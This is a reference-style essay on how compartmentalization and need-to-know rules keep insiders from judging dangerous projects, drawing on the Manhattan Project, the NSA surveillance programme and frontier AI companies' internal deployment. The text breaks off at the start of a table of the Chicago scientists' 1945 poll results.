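# Compartmentalization and secrecy as limits on insiders' ability to judge dangerous projects

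## What need-to-know rules are and what an insider must know to judge a project

Compartmentalization divides an organization's secrets so that each person gets only some of them. It developed in armies and intelligence services, and companies also use it for unreleased products and planned mergers. Its usual purpose is to limit what a spy or a careless talker can give away. But people often expect those who work on a dangerous project to notice the danger and object, and someone who knows only a few of the secrets may not have the facts to do so.

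The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary of security terms, describes compartmentalization as a way to control access to data "more finely than with hierarchical security classification alone". The hierarchy consists of Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and sorts people by how far the government trusts them. Compartments add restrictions separate from these levels, so two officers with the same Top Secret clearance may have no right to discuss their work with each other.

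Organizations use need-to-know rules to decide who gets into which compartment. They tell people only what their own task requires, whatever their rank or trustworthiness. The wording in NIST's *need-to-know* entry comes from a presidential order on classified information, and it limits access to people who require specific information "to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function". On a plain reading, an engineer who wants to see the rest of a project to decide whether it should exist has no need to know, because her task doesn't require it. The word "lawful" probably doesn't help her much, since someone else has usually decided that the work is lawful by the time she asks.

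An ordinary business can do all of this without classified documents. Suppose the directors of a furniture company decide to close a factory and sell the land. Under need-to-know rules, the payroll clerk is asked for a list of staff by length of service but isn't told that somebody else will use it to work out redundancy pay. The site manager shows a valuer round, believing a cover story that the visit is about insurance. A cover story is a false but plausible account of a project's purpose, given to outsiders or to the project's own staff. The personnel manager will have to carry out the plan, so the directors read her in, which means they formally admit her to the group allowed to know. She signs a confidentiality agreement and then hears the whole plan. All three are insiders, because they work for the organization running the project, whether or not they know its purpose. Only the personnel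 manager knows enough to tell the directors that closing the factory is a mistake.

### Secrecy between colleagues

In government, reading someone in is a formal procedure. A strict version applies to special access programmes, which the Federation of American Scientists (2013) describes as classified programmes with security measures beyond the ordinary ones, including polygraph testing and "cover". Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025), a candidate needs a final security clearance, a demonstrated need-to-know and a separate finding of eligibility. Someone already inside must nominate the candidate. Candidates must sign an agreement before the briefing, and those who refuse get no access. The security briefing covers what the critical information is and how to protect it. Offices may also cap the number of places by organization and duty position.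 Access ends when the need does, but the duty of silence continues unless officials release the person in writing.

Requiring a promise of secrecy before a briefing makes sense, because nobody can undo a briefing. But the rules put an uneasy employee in an awkward position. She cannot apply to learn more, and if she is nominated, she must make the promise before she knows what it covers.

Secrecy towards outsiders and secrecy between colleagues are easy to confuse because they tend to occur together. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, had both. Its sites had fences, military police and mail censors to guard against outsiders. Inside, workers learned only what they needed to know and could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). General Leslie Groves,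 who ran the project, designed this system. Senior scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory were an exception, because its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that they needed weekly colloquia to solve difficult problems. Under need-to-know rules, any employee can become responsible for controlling colleagues' access to information. According to a US government security briefing hosted by the document archive The Black Vault, anyone holding classified information must personally confirm a colleague's identity, clearance and need-to-know before sharing it.

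If a project is secret from outsiders but open among its staff, only the staff can raise an alarm, but they have the facts to judge it. Secrecy between colleagues withholds those facts from the staff as well.

### Four questions

How much does an insider have to know? Not everything, surely. A person can judge a bomb project without knowing how the detonator works. Four questions seem to cover it:

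1. What is the project for?
2. What harm could it do?
3. Does the reason for doing it still hold?
4. Who is checking it?

The list was made for this reference, not taken from law or research on organizations, and each later section uses it. "For" means the use of the finished thing, not of the part an insider works on. Harm includes any damage the project would do if it worked as planned, as well as any it would do if it went wrong. The third question is included because work can continue after the reason for it has lapsed. A checker must have seen the facts, because a reviewer who knows no more than the staff can add only formal approval.

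The President's Surveillance Program is a useful test of the list because five US inspectors general later reconstructed who knew what. In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect certain messages into and out of the United States without a court order. He also authorized other activities that remain secret. The danger was to privacy and the rule of law, so this is a milder case than a weapon, but the secrecy was very tight. The inspectors general's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) includes testimony from Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, that the President himself decided every request to give access to the program to someone without an operational role.

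To judge a project, an insider must first know what the work is for. The President renewed the programme about every 45 days, and each renewal rested partly on a memorandum about the terrorist threat. At the start, the CIA analysts who wrote these memoranda did not know their purpose, because nobody had briefed them on the programme. The CIA director's chief of staff then added a closing paragraph with the director's recommendation that the surveillance go ahead. He recalled that a senior White House official had originally supplied the paragraph. An analyst could agree with everything she had written and still have no opinion on the programme, because she did not know it existed.

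The staff who drafted the memoranda from 2005, which they called the "scary memos", did know that a memo identifying a threat would probably bring a renewal. It was harder to tell whether the programme was still worth having. The NSA hid the source of the programme's reports, so analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center often could not tell which reports it had produced. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director at the time, called the programme extremely valuable but conceded that hiding the source had probably kept analysts from appreciating its value. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that it had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. The people best placed to settle that disagreement while the programme ran were largely unable to identify its results.

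Insiders were less able to judge the programme's harm or whether anyone had properly checked it. Lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows, normally review one another's opinions. From October 2001 to May 2003, John Yoo was the only one of them with access to the programme. His superior, Jay Bybee, learned from the press that Yoo had worked on it. Yoo's memoranda misdescribed the scope of some of the secret activities, so they would have misled even a reader with access to them about what the government was doing. Hayden took the Attorney General's signature as assurance that the programme was lawful and that the White House and the Justice Department had reviewed it. But Attorney General John Ashcroft had signed on the same day that officials gave him access to the programme.

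When the White House gave more lawyers access to the programme in 2003, they found serious flaws, and several senior officials nearly resigned in the dispute that followed. In March 2004 the President modified parts of the programme and stopped some activities for which the Justice Department could find no legal basis. This is fairly good evidence that the department's earlier silence came at least partly from ignorance rather than agreement.

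It is not evidence that informed insiders generally object. Hayden had gathered 80 to 90 people in a conference room at the outset and explained what the President had authorized. He and his successor also gave about 49 briefings to members of Congress and their staff, and Hayden told the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community that nobody at those briefings suggested stopping. People who can answer all four questions have what they need to judge a project, but they may still keep quiet because they approve or are afraid.

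Officials may also want secrecy because it keeps overseers out. Inside Defense, a trade publication, reports that the Pentagon has put programmes under special access controls to evade oversight rules. This motive is hard to prove in any one case because the same restrictions keep out both auditors and spies.

### Three ways of not knowing

An insider who cannot answer one of the four questions may be in any of three situations, which look alike from outside. If the ground beneath the furniture factory is poisoned, the directors may know from a soil report and be withholding the fact. Or the knowledge may be scattered. A foreman remembers burying drums of solvent, the gardener knows where nothing grows, and the canteen manager has complained about the taste of the water, but nobody has put the three together. Or nobody may have found out, because nobody has checked. In all three cases, the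 clerk who handles the paperwork for the sale could truthfully say she knew of no danger.

Each case needs a different remedy. If a report exists but is hidden, someone has to disclose it. If the facts are scattered, someone needs permission to talk to the foreman, the gardener and the canteen manager. A general policy of openness might do surprisingly little here, because none of them holds anything that seems worth disclosing. If nobody has tested the soil, disclosure and conversation won't help, and the company has to test it. Blame also depends on the case. Directors who hide a report are deceiving their staff, while directors who never tested the soil may only be careless, unless they avoided testing for fear of what they would find.

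Need-to-know rules withhold facts by design. They can also stop people who each hold some of the facts from comparing notes, and they can keep a fact from being discovered at all. Yoo's first memorandum on the programme is an example of the last effect. He argued that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the statute on wiretapping for intelligence purposes, could not bind the President in matters of national security. He did not address a section of the same statute that lifts the warrant requirement for 15 days after Congress declares war, which arguably shows that Congress did mean to bind the President in wartime. His memoranda also omitted *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a leading 1952 Supreme Court case on the division of power between President and Congress. Both the section and the case were public, but the White House kept the memorandum's existence secret, so omissions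 that a second reader might have caught in an afternoon stood for about two years. Yoo gave the inspectors no interview, and he may have left the two points out on purpose rather than overlooked them, which would make this partly a case of withholding.

### The terms for AI companies

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, raise the same questions in private industry. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model, which is reason enough for these companies to worry about spies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. The company uses the model for its own work, often before releasing it to the public and sometimes without ever releasing it, and outsiders know very little about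 this use. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as carry out a major cyberattack. The developer publishes the results in a system card, which also describes the model's safeguards.

These evaluations matter more than a safety test on a familiar machine would, because developers don't write a model's abilities into it one by one. Until someone runs the test, there may be nobody in the company who knows what harm a new model could do, so even candid managers couldn't tell their staff. Once someone has run it, managers can share or withhold the result. A company need not publish a system card for a model it uses only internally, so its own staff may have nothing to read. Stix and colleagues propose that companies write a system card before internal deployment and share it with relevant government agencies and with "cleared internal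 staff". That would inform more insiders than a bare need-to-know rule does, though employees without clearance would still have to rely on the judgement of those who have it.

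## Dividing the work so that each person sees one part: the Manhattan Project

Most of the people who built the first atomic bomb could not have answered even the first of the four questions, what the project was for. General Leslie Groves wanted it that way. After the war, he called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and said his rule was that each man should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing ...". *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history by the National Counterintelligence Center, quotes him and describes how his officers applied the rule.

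Groves inherited the policy from the civilian committees that ran American uranium research from 1940, which had divided up their secrets mainly within research organizations. The Army extended the policy to nearly everything. Its regulations required managers to organize employees into small teams, each working on its own phase of the job, and barred them from inspecting or discussing the work of other teams. Officers broke up the blueprints for the production plants so that nobody who held one part could learn much about the whole. Equipment orders prohibited suppliers from making and assembling an item in the same place. When the plants were ready to start, their managers split the orders for raw materials among several suppliers, because a single supplier might have guessed what the materials were for.

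The distance between sites also helped keep workers from seeing the whole project. Oak Ridge in Tennessee produced enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State produced plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the weapon. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Every employee had a badge showing their photograph, job and clearance level, which usually depended on the job. Construction workers, metallurgical workers and junior engineers generally had red or blue badges and learned only what their tasks required. Senior scientists and engineers had white badges and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb.

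Even people who handled the project's letters might not have understood them, because security officers gave code names to sites, materials and the better-known scientists. Los Alamos was Site Y, plutonium was 94, and Arthur Compton, the physicist who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, was A. H. Comas.

### Contact between laboratories

The Chicago laboratory worked under a cover name, the Metallurgical Laboratory, Time magazine reported in August 1945. Its research overlapped with that of Los Alamos, so in June 1943 Groves met Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, to settle what their staffs could tell each other. They agreed that the two laboratories would exchange only information that helped the work at both. They named the people who could take part and limited them to formal reports, secret letters and visits. To exchange information on the most sensitive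 matters, Oppenheimer or a group leader chosen for the purpose had to travel to Chicago.

Some subjects were off limits, including production reactors, military weapons and the timetables for the various parts of the project. The restriction on timetables matters for anyone who might have wanted to object, because an employee who doesn't know the schedule can easily put off an objection until it is too late. A Chicago scientist could know that the project was building a bomb and still have no official way to learn from Los Alamos how soon it would be ready. Compton presumably knew more than his staff, so the timetable may have reached some of them informally.

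### What Congress knew

Groves said that the secrecy policy applied to everyone, including members of Congress and the executive branch. He had little need to explain the project to Congress while it was small enough to run on money that Congress had already given the War Department. That changed when the project's leaders estimated that they would need at least $600 million for the 1945 fiscal year.

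President Roosevelt then had three senior officials brief the leaders of both parties in Congress: Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War; Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime science office; and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff. In February 1944 they told three leaders of the House of Representatives about the project's history and cost, the bomb's likely destructive power, and its possible role in winning the war. Four senators heard the same briefing in June. All seven legislators promised their help and kept the great majority of their colleagues ignorant of the project for the rest of the year.

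Albert Engel of Michigan, a member of the House Appropriations Committee, had heard rumours of extravagance and waste, and in February 1945 he refused to approve the next year's money without more information. Stimson and another congressman talked him out of objecting on the floor of the House by promising him a visit to some of the project's outlying installations. In May, Groves escorted Engel and four other members of the committee around Oak Ridge for two days, and they left convinced that the money had been well spent.

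Outsiders did some checking, mostly of the spending. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls the secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it let the project's leaders make decisions with little regard for ordinary peacetime politics. That was an advantage if the aim was to finish quickly. But only a few members of Congress knew about the bomb, and they had learned of it from the men responsible for building it. An Oak Ridge employee who assumed that Congress as a whole had looked into the project would have been wrong.

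### How many people worked on the bomb, and how many knew

The usual figure for the workforce is about 125,000. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, traced it to a once-secret personnel report, which gives peak employment by the project's contractors as 125,310, in June 1944. Far more people than that worked on the project over time. Wellerstein used a graph in the same report to put total hires at about 610,000 by the end of 1946. He estimated that it took roughly 485,000 people to build the wartime bombs, assuming that about 17 per cent of the workforce left and was replaced each month and subtracting everyone hired after August 1945.

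These totals are rough because turnover varied a good deal between sites and months, and someone who left and came back may count twice. The National Academies' *Identifying the Veteran Population* gives 500,000 to 600,000 for a slightly longer period, but it relies partly on Wellerstein, so it isn't much of an independent check.

Turnover among construction workers at Hanford averaged 20 per cent a month, which implies a typical stay of about five months, hardly long enough to piece together the project's purpose. The personnel report also recorded why workers resigned: illness (their own or a relative's), moving, another job, dislike of the working conditions, living conditions or wages, and joining the armed forces. The percentages Wellerstein gives for these reasons add up to 100, so nobody was recorded as quitting over what the plant was for. Perhaps the clerks had no category for that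 reason, but more likely it seldom came up, because the workers didn't know what the plant was for.

Estimates of how many people knew the project's purpose are much less reliable than the employment figures. LIFE magazine described laboratory staff, clerks and scientists at Oak Ridge sounding each other out without result, under threat of ten years in prison or a $10,000 fine. In August 1945 the magazine estimated that no more than a few dozen men in the country had known the full meaning of the project, and that perhaps a thousand others had known that it involved atoms. This can hardly be more than an informed guess, because nobody had surveyed the staff and a list of clearances would not show who had worked out the purpose on their own.

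The magazine's second number, a thousand people, looks low. Los Alamos had up to a couple of thousand people on its payroll, by Wellerstein's reading of the employment graph, and its senior scientists knew what they were designing. Many scientists at Chicago and elsewhere knew as well. But the share is small either way. A thousand people would be less than 1 per cent of the workforce at its peak, and five thousand would be about 4 per cent.

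Some outsiders came closer to the truth than the staff did. In late 1943, several Tennessee newspapers reported a remark by Brigadier General Thomas Frazier, the head of the state's draft administration, that the Clinton Engineer Works (Oak Ridge's official name) was secretly producing a weapon that might end the war. The Office of Censorship had the story withdrawn before many people could read it.

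### What one operator could work out

Ruth Huddleston was working in a hosiery mill in the Tennessee hills when some of the other women suggested that she apply for a job at Oak Ridge. She was a cubicle operator there in 1944 and 1945, when she was 18 and 19. She described the work in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Ruth Huddleston's Interview*. It was recorded in 2018, when she was 92, so she may have misremembered some details.

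She knew the area before the Army came, when it was farmland, and she watched the buildings go up very quickly. Guards boarded her bus at the gate to inspect badges and checked everyone again at the entrance to the plant. After she had trained for some weeks, her managers told her never to tell anyone what she did there, and said she would be fined and dismissed if she did. Then they took her to a room where 20 or 30 women sat on stools in front of metal cabinets covered with gauges. If a needle drifted too far left or right, she adjusted the controls to bring it back. If that failed, she called a supervisor, and sometimes they had to shut the unit down.

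She was running a calutron, a machine that uses a powerful magnet to separate the rare kind of uranium needed for a bomb from the common kind. She didn't know this, though she believed she was helping to win the war. When managers asked for volunteers to work longer hours, everyone on her shift agreed, and nobody explained why the extra hours were needed.

Other operators heard a little more, though not all of it was true. Gladys Owens, an operator at Y-12, recalled a man in authority telling her training class that he could explain how to do the job but not what it was, and that "if our enemy gets it first, God help us!" This wording comes from *Both construction and operations continue to increase*, a history published by the plant; other versions differ slightly. According to a second account from Y-12, the operators believed their product was a kind of catalyst that was very important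 to the war effort. This fits the National Counterintelligence Center's statement that officials gave workers at the plant a plausible but misleading explanation of the process and the product. Officials presented this cover story to the project's own staff as a confidence that would help them do their jobs.

The women who operated the calutrons could learn little about the process from their equipment. According to Amusing Planet's blog article *The Calutron Girls Who Helped Built The Atomic Bomb* (2022), nobody explained the letters on the knobs, and the women learned rules about which voltages to raise to get the "Q and R" they wanted. As the uranium became more enriched, engineers altered the meters so that operators could keep aiming for the same reading. George Banic, who worked on the calutrons for years, remarked that the women neither knew the purity of the material nor needed to.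 The engineers may only have wanted to keep the job simple, but their alterations meant that the women could not tell from the meters that the product was changing.

Operators had some clues about the work. Owens told Ray Smith, the plant's historian, that any bobby pins in her hair would fly out, so an operator could infer that a very strong magnet was nearby. Anyone could see that the plant was enormous and that the government was in a hurry. The warning about the enemy suggested a race. Together, these clues might have led a thoughtful operator to suspect a new weapon, but not to guess that one bomb could destroy a city. Huddleston did think about a more immediate danger. When her daughter asked whether she had ever worried that the machine might blow up, she said that of course she had.

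Comparing notes could have helped, but it was risky. Huddleston couldn't remember ever wondering aloud with the other women about what they were doing, and in old age this puzzled her. One likely reason is that some operators had noticed that colleagues who asked too many questions soon lost their jobs, according to an article the Department of Energy supplied to Oak Ridge Today (2018).

She could therefore answer the first of the four questions only by saying that the work was for the war. She knew almost nothing about the harm the product could do. The training class heard a reason for the work, that the enemy might get there first, but the operators had no way to find out whether this was true or stayed true. The only checks she saw were on her badge and her needle.

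She was at work when she heard about Hiroshima. According to Blue Ridge Country's *Girl Power, Circa 1940*, her supervisor announced that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb and told the women, "you had a part in making that bomb." Her first thought was that her boyfriend would be coming home from the war. Then she thought about the dead, and she disliked the idea that she had helped kill them. She still disliked it in 2018, but she also thought that somebody had to do such work. It isn't clear that she would have refused if she had known what the work was for, and because her managers kept that from her, they never had to find out.

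Owens returned to Oak Ridge in 2004 and asked Smith to show her what she had been doing there, because she had never understood it. By then she almost certainly knew about the bomb. She still did not understand the engineering, but she could have formed an opinion of the bomb without it.

### The exception at Los Alamos

At Los Alamos, scientists with white badges could attend Oppenheimer's frequent lectures on the project's progress and its main remaining problems. This departed sharply from Groves's rule, because a physicist working on one component could hear about problems with the others.

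Oppenheimer had good reason to insist on these meetings. A calutron operator had a fixed task, and somebody else had already worked out how her needle should behave. But nobody had ever designed an atomic bomb, so the physicists, chemists and explosives specialists couldn't say in advance which of their colleagues' results they would need. A rule that gave them only what their task required would have been hard to apply. The case for openness was that it would help get the bomb built, and the scientists' ability to judge the project was a by-product.

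People at the lectures knew the purpose of the work and understood the harm it could do better than almost anyone alive. They were less able to judge whether the reason for it still held, since that depended on intelligence about Germany's bomb programme, which no lecture on bomb design would supply. The openness did not extend outside the laboratory, and the scientists' contact with Chicago was restricted. Inside, staff with red or blue badges still worked on a need-to-know basis. Groves had some grounds for worry, since Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the laboratory, was passing its secrets to the Soviet Union.

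Edward Condon, a prominent physicist, found even this arrangement intolerable. He had come to Los Alamos from the research laboratories of Westinghouse, the electrical company, and after only a month he decided he would be more useful to the war effort back there. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, he said that he found the security policy morbidly depressing and that it amounted to attempting an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". He could not accept that compartmentalization within the project was proper.

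Condon is a rare case of a senior insider who left over secrecy. By his own account he wanted the work to go faster, so his departure should not be counted as an objection to the bomb. Unlike Huddleston, he understood the work well enough to see how secrecy was harming it, and he had a respected job to go back to.

### Did the rules slow the work?

Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who had first pressed for secrecy about uranium research, told a committee of Congress after the war that compartmentalization had kept scientists from realizing they could produce enough of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb. He claimed they had failed to put two and two together because "the two two's were in a different compartment". Without compartmentalization, he said, the United States could have had the material eighteen months earlier.

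Nobody can rerun the project without compartmentalization to test Szilard's claim that it caused delay, and he had long been at odds with the Army. By early 1943 the Army was already putting up buildings at Oak Ridge to separate uranium-235, so the realization that he thought came late must have come before then. Much of the delay, if there was one, was probably due to the civilian committees that ran the research before the Army took over. Szilard also complained that compartmentalization hadn't been very successful, because important matters gradually leaked through anyway. Both complaints could be true, since leaked information may arrive too late to be useful, but the more the scientists learned through leaks, the less delay the rules can have caused.

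More cautious critics are in some ways more persuasive, because they had every reason to want the project to succeed and several of them had helped to run it. In December 1942 Compton suggested that it might be wise to free more responsible people from the restrictions, because he feared that poor exchange of information was delaying solutions to problems. Groves's own scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the proposed rules for Chicago and Los Alamos might prove too strict. Oppenheimer and Edward Teller, another physicist at Los Alamos, were uneasy about them within weeks. British officials who arrived in late 1942 thought that compartmentalization had already gone too far for efficient work, and found that the Americans were using it as an excuse to withhold information from them.

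Groves replied that his rule made the work more efficient by keeping people to their own jobs. He argued that the project existed to make a particular product, not to let individuals satisfy their curiosity. *Time* reported in 1946 that most of the scientists regarded him as a fanatically secretive militarist. The historian Stanley Goldberg was more sympathetic in *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), arguing that Groves understood that the scientists' work was crucial but also that it was only one of many critical components of the project. If Goldberg is right, showing that secrecy wasted the scientists' time doesn't settle the argument, because Groves also had to build and run factories and keep the project secret from the enemy.

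The calutrons are fairly good evidence for his view. At Berkeley, where physicists developed the machines, only people with advanced degrees had operated them, and one manager called handing them over to women straight out of high school "more or less an act of faith". The women did extraordinarily well. According to Oak Ridge Today, scientists at the controls tended to get absorbed in finding out what had gone wrong, whereas the operators called a supervisor. The women's lack of knowledge did not hurt their performance in this job and may even have helped it.

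James Franck, a physicist in the Chicago laboratory, probably came closest to a fair verdict on the dispute. In September 1945 he admitted that the Army had been right to be unrelenting about secrecy, but he thought the secrecy had wasted a lot of talent and time.

Like Szilard, Condon and Groves, Franck was weighing how much compartmentalization hindered the work. None of them was addressing whether the staff could judge if the project should continue. Making that judgement is more like designing a bomb than watching a needle, because the relevant facts are spread among people who can't know in advance which facts will matter. Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to relax the rule for the designers because there would have been no bomb without them. No one in charge had a similar reason to relax it so that the staff could judge the project, and under Groves's rule, wanting to know the purpose of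 the work counted as curiosity.

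## Withholding the facts that justified the project: Germany's missing bomb and the scientists' petitions

Many of the scientists at Los Alamos and Chicago who knew about the bomb had joined the project because they feared that Germany would build one first. Intelligence officers, who reported to Groves, were responsible for finding out whether Germany was trying to.

### When people learned that Germany had no bomb

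The fear started as a reasonable guess. In June 1942 Arthur Compton warned in a memo that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943. He had no access to intelligence, according to Alex Wellerstein's history blog, Restricted Data, and simply assumed that German physicists knew what American physicists knew. They did, more or less. But at about the same time the Germans decided that a bomb would take too much effort, and they went on with a modest programme of reactor research. Wellerstein's account of what the Allies then learned gives these dates:

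| Date | Who | What they believed |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1943 | British intelligence | The German programme was going nowhere. The British told the Manhattan Project's intelligence staff. |
| January 1944 | Groves | A German atomic weapon was unlikely, but he could not accept this as final. |
| February 1944 | Stimson, briefing leaders of Congress | The United States was probably in a race with the enemy. |
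| June 1944 | Stimson, briefing leaders of Congress | There had been a serious race with Germany in the early part of the work. |
| Late November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of the Alsos mission | Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. He reported this to Groves. |
| Spring 1945 | Groves | He was finally convinced, after the Allies had seized Germany's materials and scientists. |

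The Alsos mission was a team of officers and scientists who followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out how close Germany was to a bomb. Groves commanded it and, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), was furious to learn that its code name was Greek for "grove". In November 1944 the team reached Strasbourg, where several leading German scientists had university posts. The scientists wouldn't talk, HistoryNet reports, but Goudsmit found a large collection of their papers and took it away to read. It included correspondence with Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist. Goudsmit also drew on interviews, laboratory inspections and tests of river water for radioactivity.

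Groves had some excuse for doubting the result. His agents could report only that they had not seen a bomb project, and they might have missed one. Even Goudsmit wanted further confirmation. But the doubt also suited Groves, because the slightest chance of a German bomb could justify almost anything.

It is harder to say when the scientists found out. Wellerstein thinks that by the end of 1944 even those at Los Alamos had realized that Germany would not be the target. In Chicago, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, wrote that they had been "living in constant apprehension" about German progress until the last day of the war in Europe. If so, they went on worrying for more than five months after Goudsmit reached his conclusion. They may have exaggerated, because they were explaining to the Secretary of War why people who had pressed for the bomb now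 had doubts about using it. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, describes the fear of a German bomb as already fading in 1943. Still, Groves would probably not have needed to give an order to keep the Alsos findings from Chicago, because the need-to-know rule already covered them.

### Joseph Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British delegation at Los Alamos, thought that the only way to stop Germany from using an atomic bomb was to have one and threaten to retaliate. He never meant the Allies to use it, even on the Germans. His reason for working on the bomb was unusually narrow, and it no longer applied if there was no German bomb. Miller (2005) quotes his explanation in *Leaving Manhatten Project*.

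*Rotblat Account* describes how Rotblat changed his mind. In March 1944 he was living with the family of James Chadwick, the head of the British delegation, when Groves came to dinner. Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allied with the United States against Germany. Rotblat did not claim to remember the exact words, but their meaning shocked him. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr told Rotblat that he feared an arms race between East and West. Towards the end of 1944 Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, and he asked to go home.

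He had learned much of this by luck. As a young physicist, he dined with Groves only because he was lodging with the Chadwicks.

When Rotblat tried to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed Chadwick a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had been meeting someone in Santa Fe on a private matter, with Chadwick's permission but against a security regulation. The agents had included dated conversations that Rotblat could easily disprove, and the chief conceded that the dossier was worthless, but he still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They settled on the cover story that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

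He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. A box of all his research notes and letters disappeared between Washington and New York, and he never got it back. He did not say who he thought had taken it. The ban on giving his reasons probably mattered more than the box, because a colleague who asked why he had left would have heard about his wife and nothing about Germany.

Historians treat this story with some caution. Rotblat apparently first made it public in 1985, and Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, called it more complicated than it seems. He also points readers to a biography by Andrew Brown that discusses other factors in Rotblat's decision to leave. Rotblat's own accounts vary a little. According to Digital Commonwealth's summary of an interview, he left because the bomb would not be ready before the war in Europe ended. In a passage quoted in Underwood's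 *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he says he had doubted from the beginning that his work was justified and had stayed only in case the Germans found a shortcut.

These versions fit together reasonably well. The cover story is a bigger problem because it may have been partly true. Rotblat's wife was in Poland, and he presumably did worry about her. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) wrote that he had left out personal matters but that "their exclusion does not mean that they are unimportant". The news about Germany may have been one of several reasons he left when he did.

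### What the Chicago scientists knew in mid-1945

By the summer of 1945 Germany had surrendered, and the scientists at Chicago had turned their attention to what the Army would do with the bomb. They had some information. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which Stimson chaired and which advised on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, against a target of military significance. Compton reported these findings to the laboratory, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Szilard also inferred that a test was near when officials suddenly prohibited telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos.

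But "military significance" described the target vaguely. In the committee's fuller wording, which Ptak (2008) reproduces, the target was to be a military installation or war plant "surrounded by or adjacent to homes". A scientist who heard only the shorter version could have pictured a naval base. Szilard, at least, assumed the government meant to bomb cities.

The scientists were less able to judge what would happen if the bomb were not used. Franck and colleagues conceded that a surprise attack might save American lives, but they gave no estimate and did not discuss the planned invasion of Japan. Compton complained in a cover note that they had failed to consider "the probable net saving of many lives". This was a little unfair, since they had mentioned that lives might be saved, and nobody could have estimated the number properly without knowing the invasion plans.

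The Chicago scientists also had no access to intelligence on Japan's peace approaches. American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages, which in July showed Tokyo trying to bring in the Soviet Union as a mediator. The translations and summaries were marked "Top Secret Ultra" (National Security Archive, 2005), and people working on reactors and plutonium had no need to know what they contained. History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings* reports that the archive's later documents include requests by Secretary of War Stimson to modify the demand for unconditional surrender, and evidence that General Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, had doubts about using the bomb on cities. The Chicago scientists were raising much the same points without knowing that Stimson and Marshall had raised them too.

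Franck and his colleagues also underestimated the bomb's power. They thought that in ten years a bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT, and they doubted that the first ones would be powerful enough to make Japan give in. Eight weeks later, the Hiroshima bomb exploded with a force of about 15,000 tons. Los Alamos might not have been able to correct them in June, because nobody had yet tested a bomb. The bomb's power was still to be discovered, whereas officials already had the invasion plans and the intercepted messages.

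### The Franck Report

Within days of hearing from Compton, seven of the Chicago scientists wrote a report for Stimson, with James Franck as chairman and Eugene Rabinowitch, a chemist, doing most of the drafting. They argued that because the basic science was common knowledge, secrecy could protect an American monopoly for only a few years, after which the crowded cities of the United States would be very vulnerable to attack. The country would then need an international agreement to control atomic weapons, they wrote, but other nations would find it hard to trust a country that had prepared such a weapon in secret and used it without warning.

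Franck and colleagues therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could then use it on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. They also argued that if international control was hopeless, the United States should delay revealing the bomb and build up its lead, because revealing it would immediately start an arms race.

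Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so Franck had to leave it with an assistant. Nobody knows whether Stimson read it. Four days later the Interim Committee's scientific panel (Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence) said it could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Rabinowitch remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall", because scientists could write to Washington or go there and talk to somebody but never got a reaction.

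When Rabinowitch asked to publish the report in 1946, the project's censors cut several passages that had little to do with security. One was so heavily inked over that Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, could read it only after finding an original copy. The passage appears to say that other nations might come to see the United States as "a nascent Germany", though he was unsure of the word "nascent".

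### The Chicago poll

In July, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who directed the Chicago laboratory, to poll the scientists. The question, as Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They’d Listened to the Scientists* gives it, was which of five procedures came closest to their choice for using "any new weapons that may develop" in the war against Japan. Even in a secret ballot among people who were making an atomic bomb, the question did not name it. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, sent Compton these results:

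| Procedure | Votes | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
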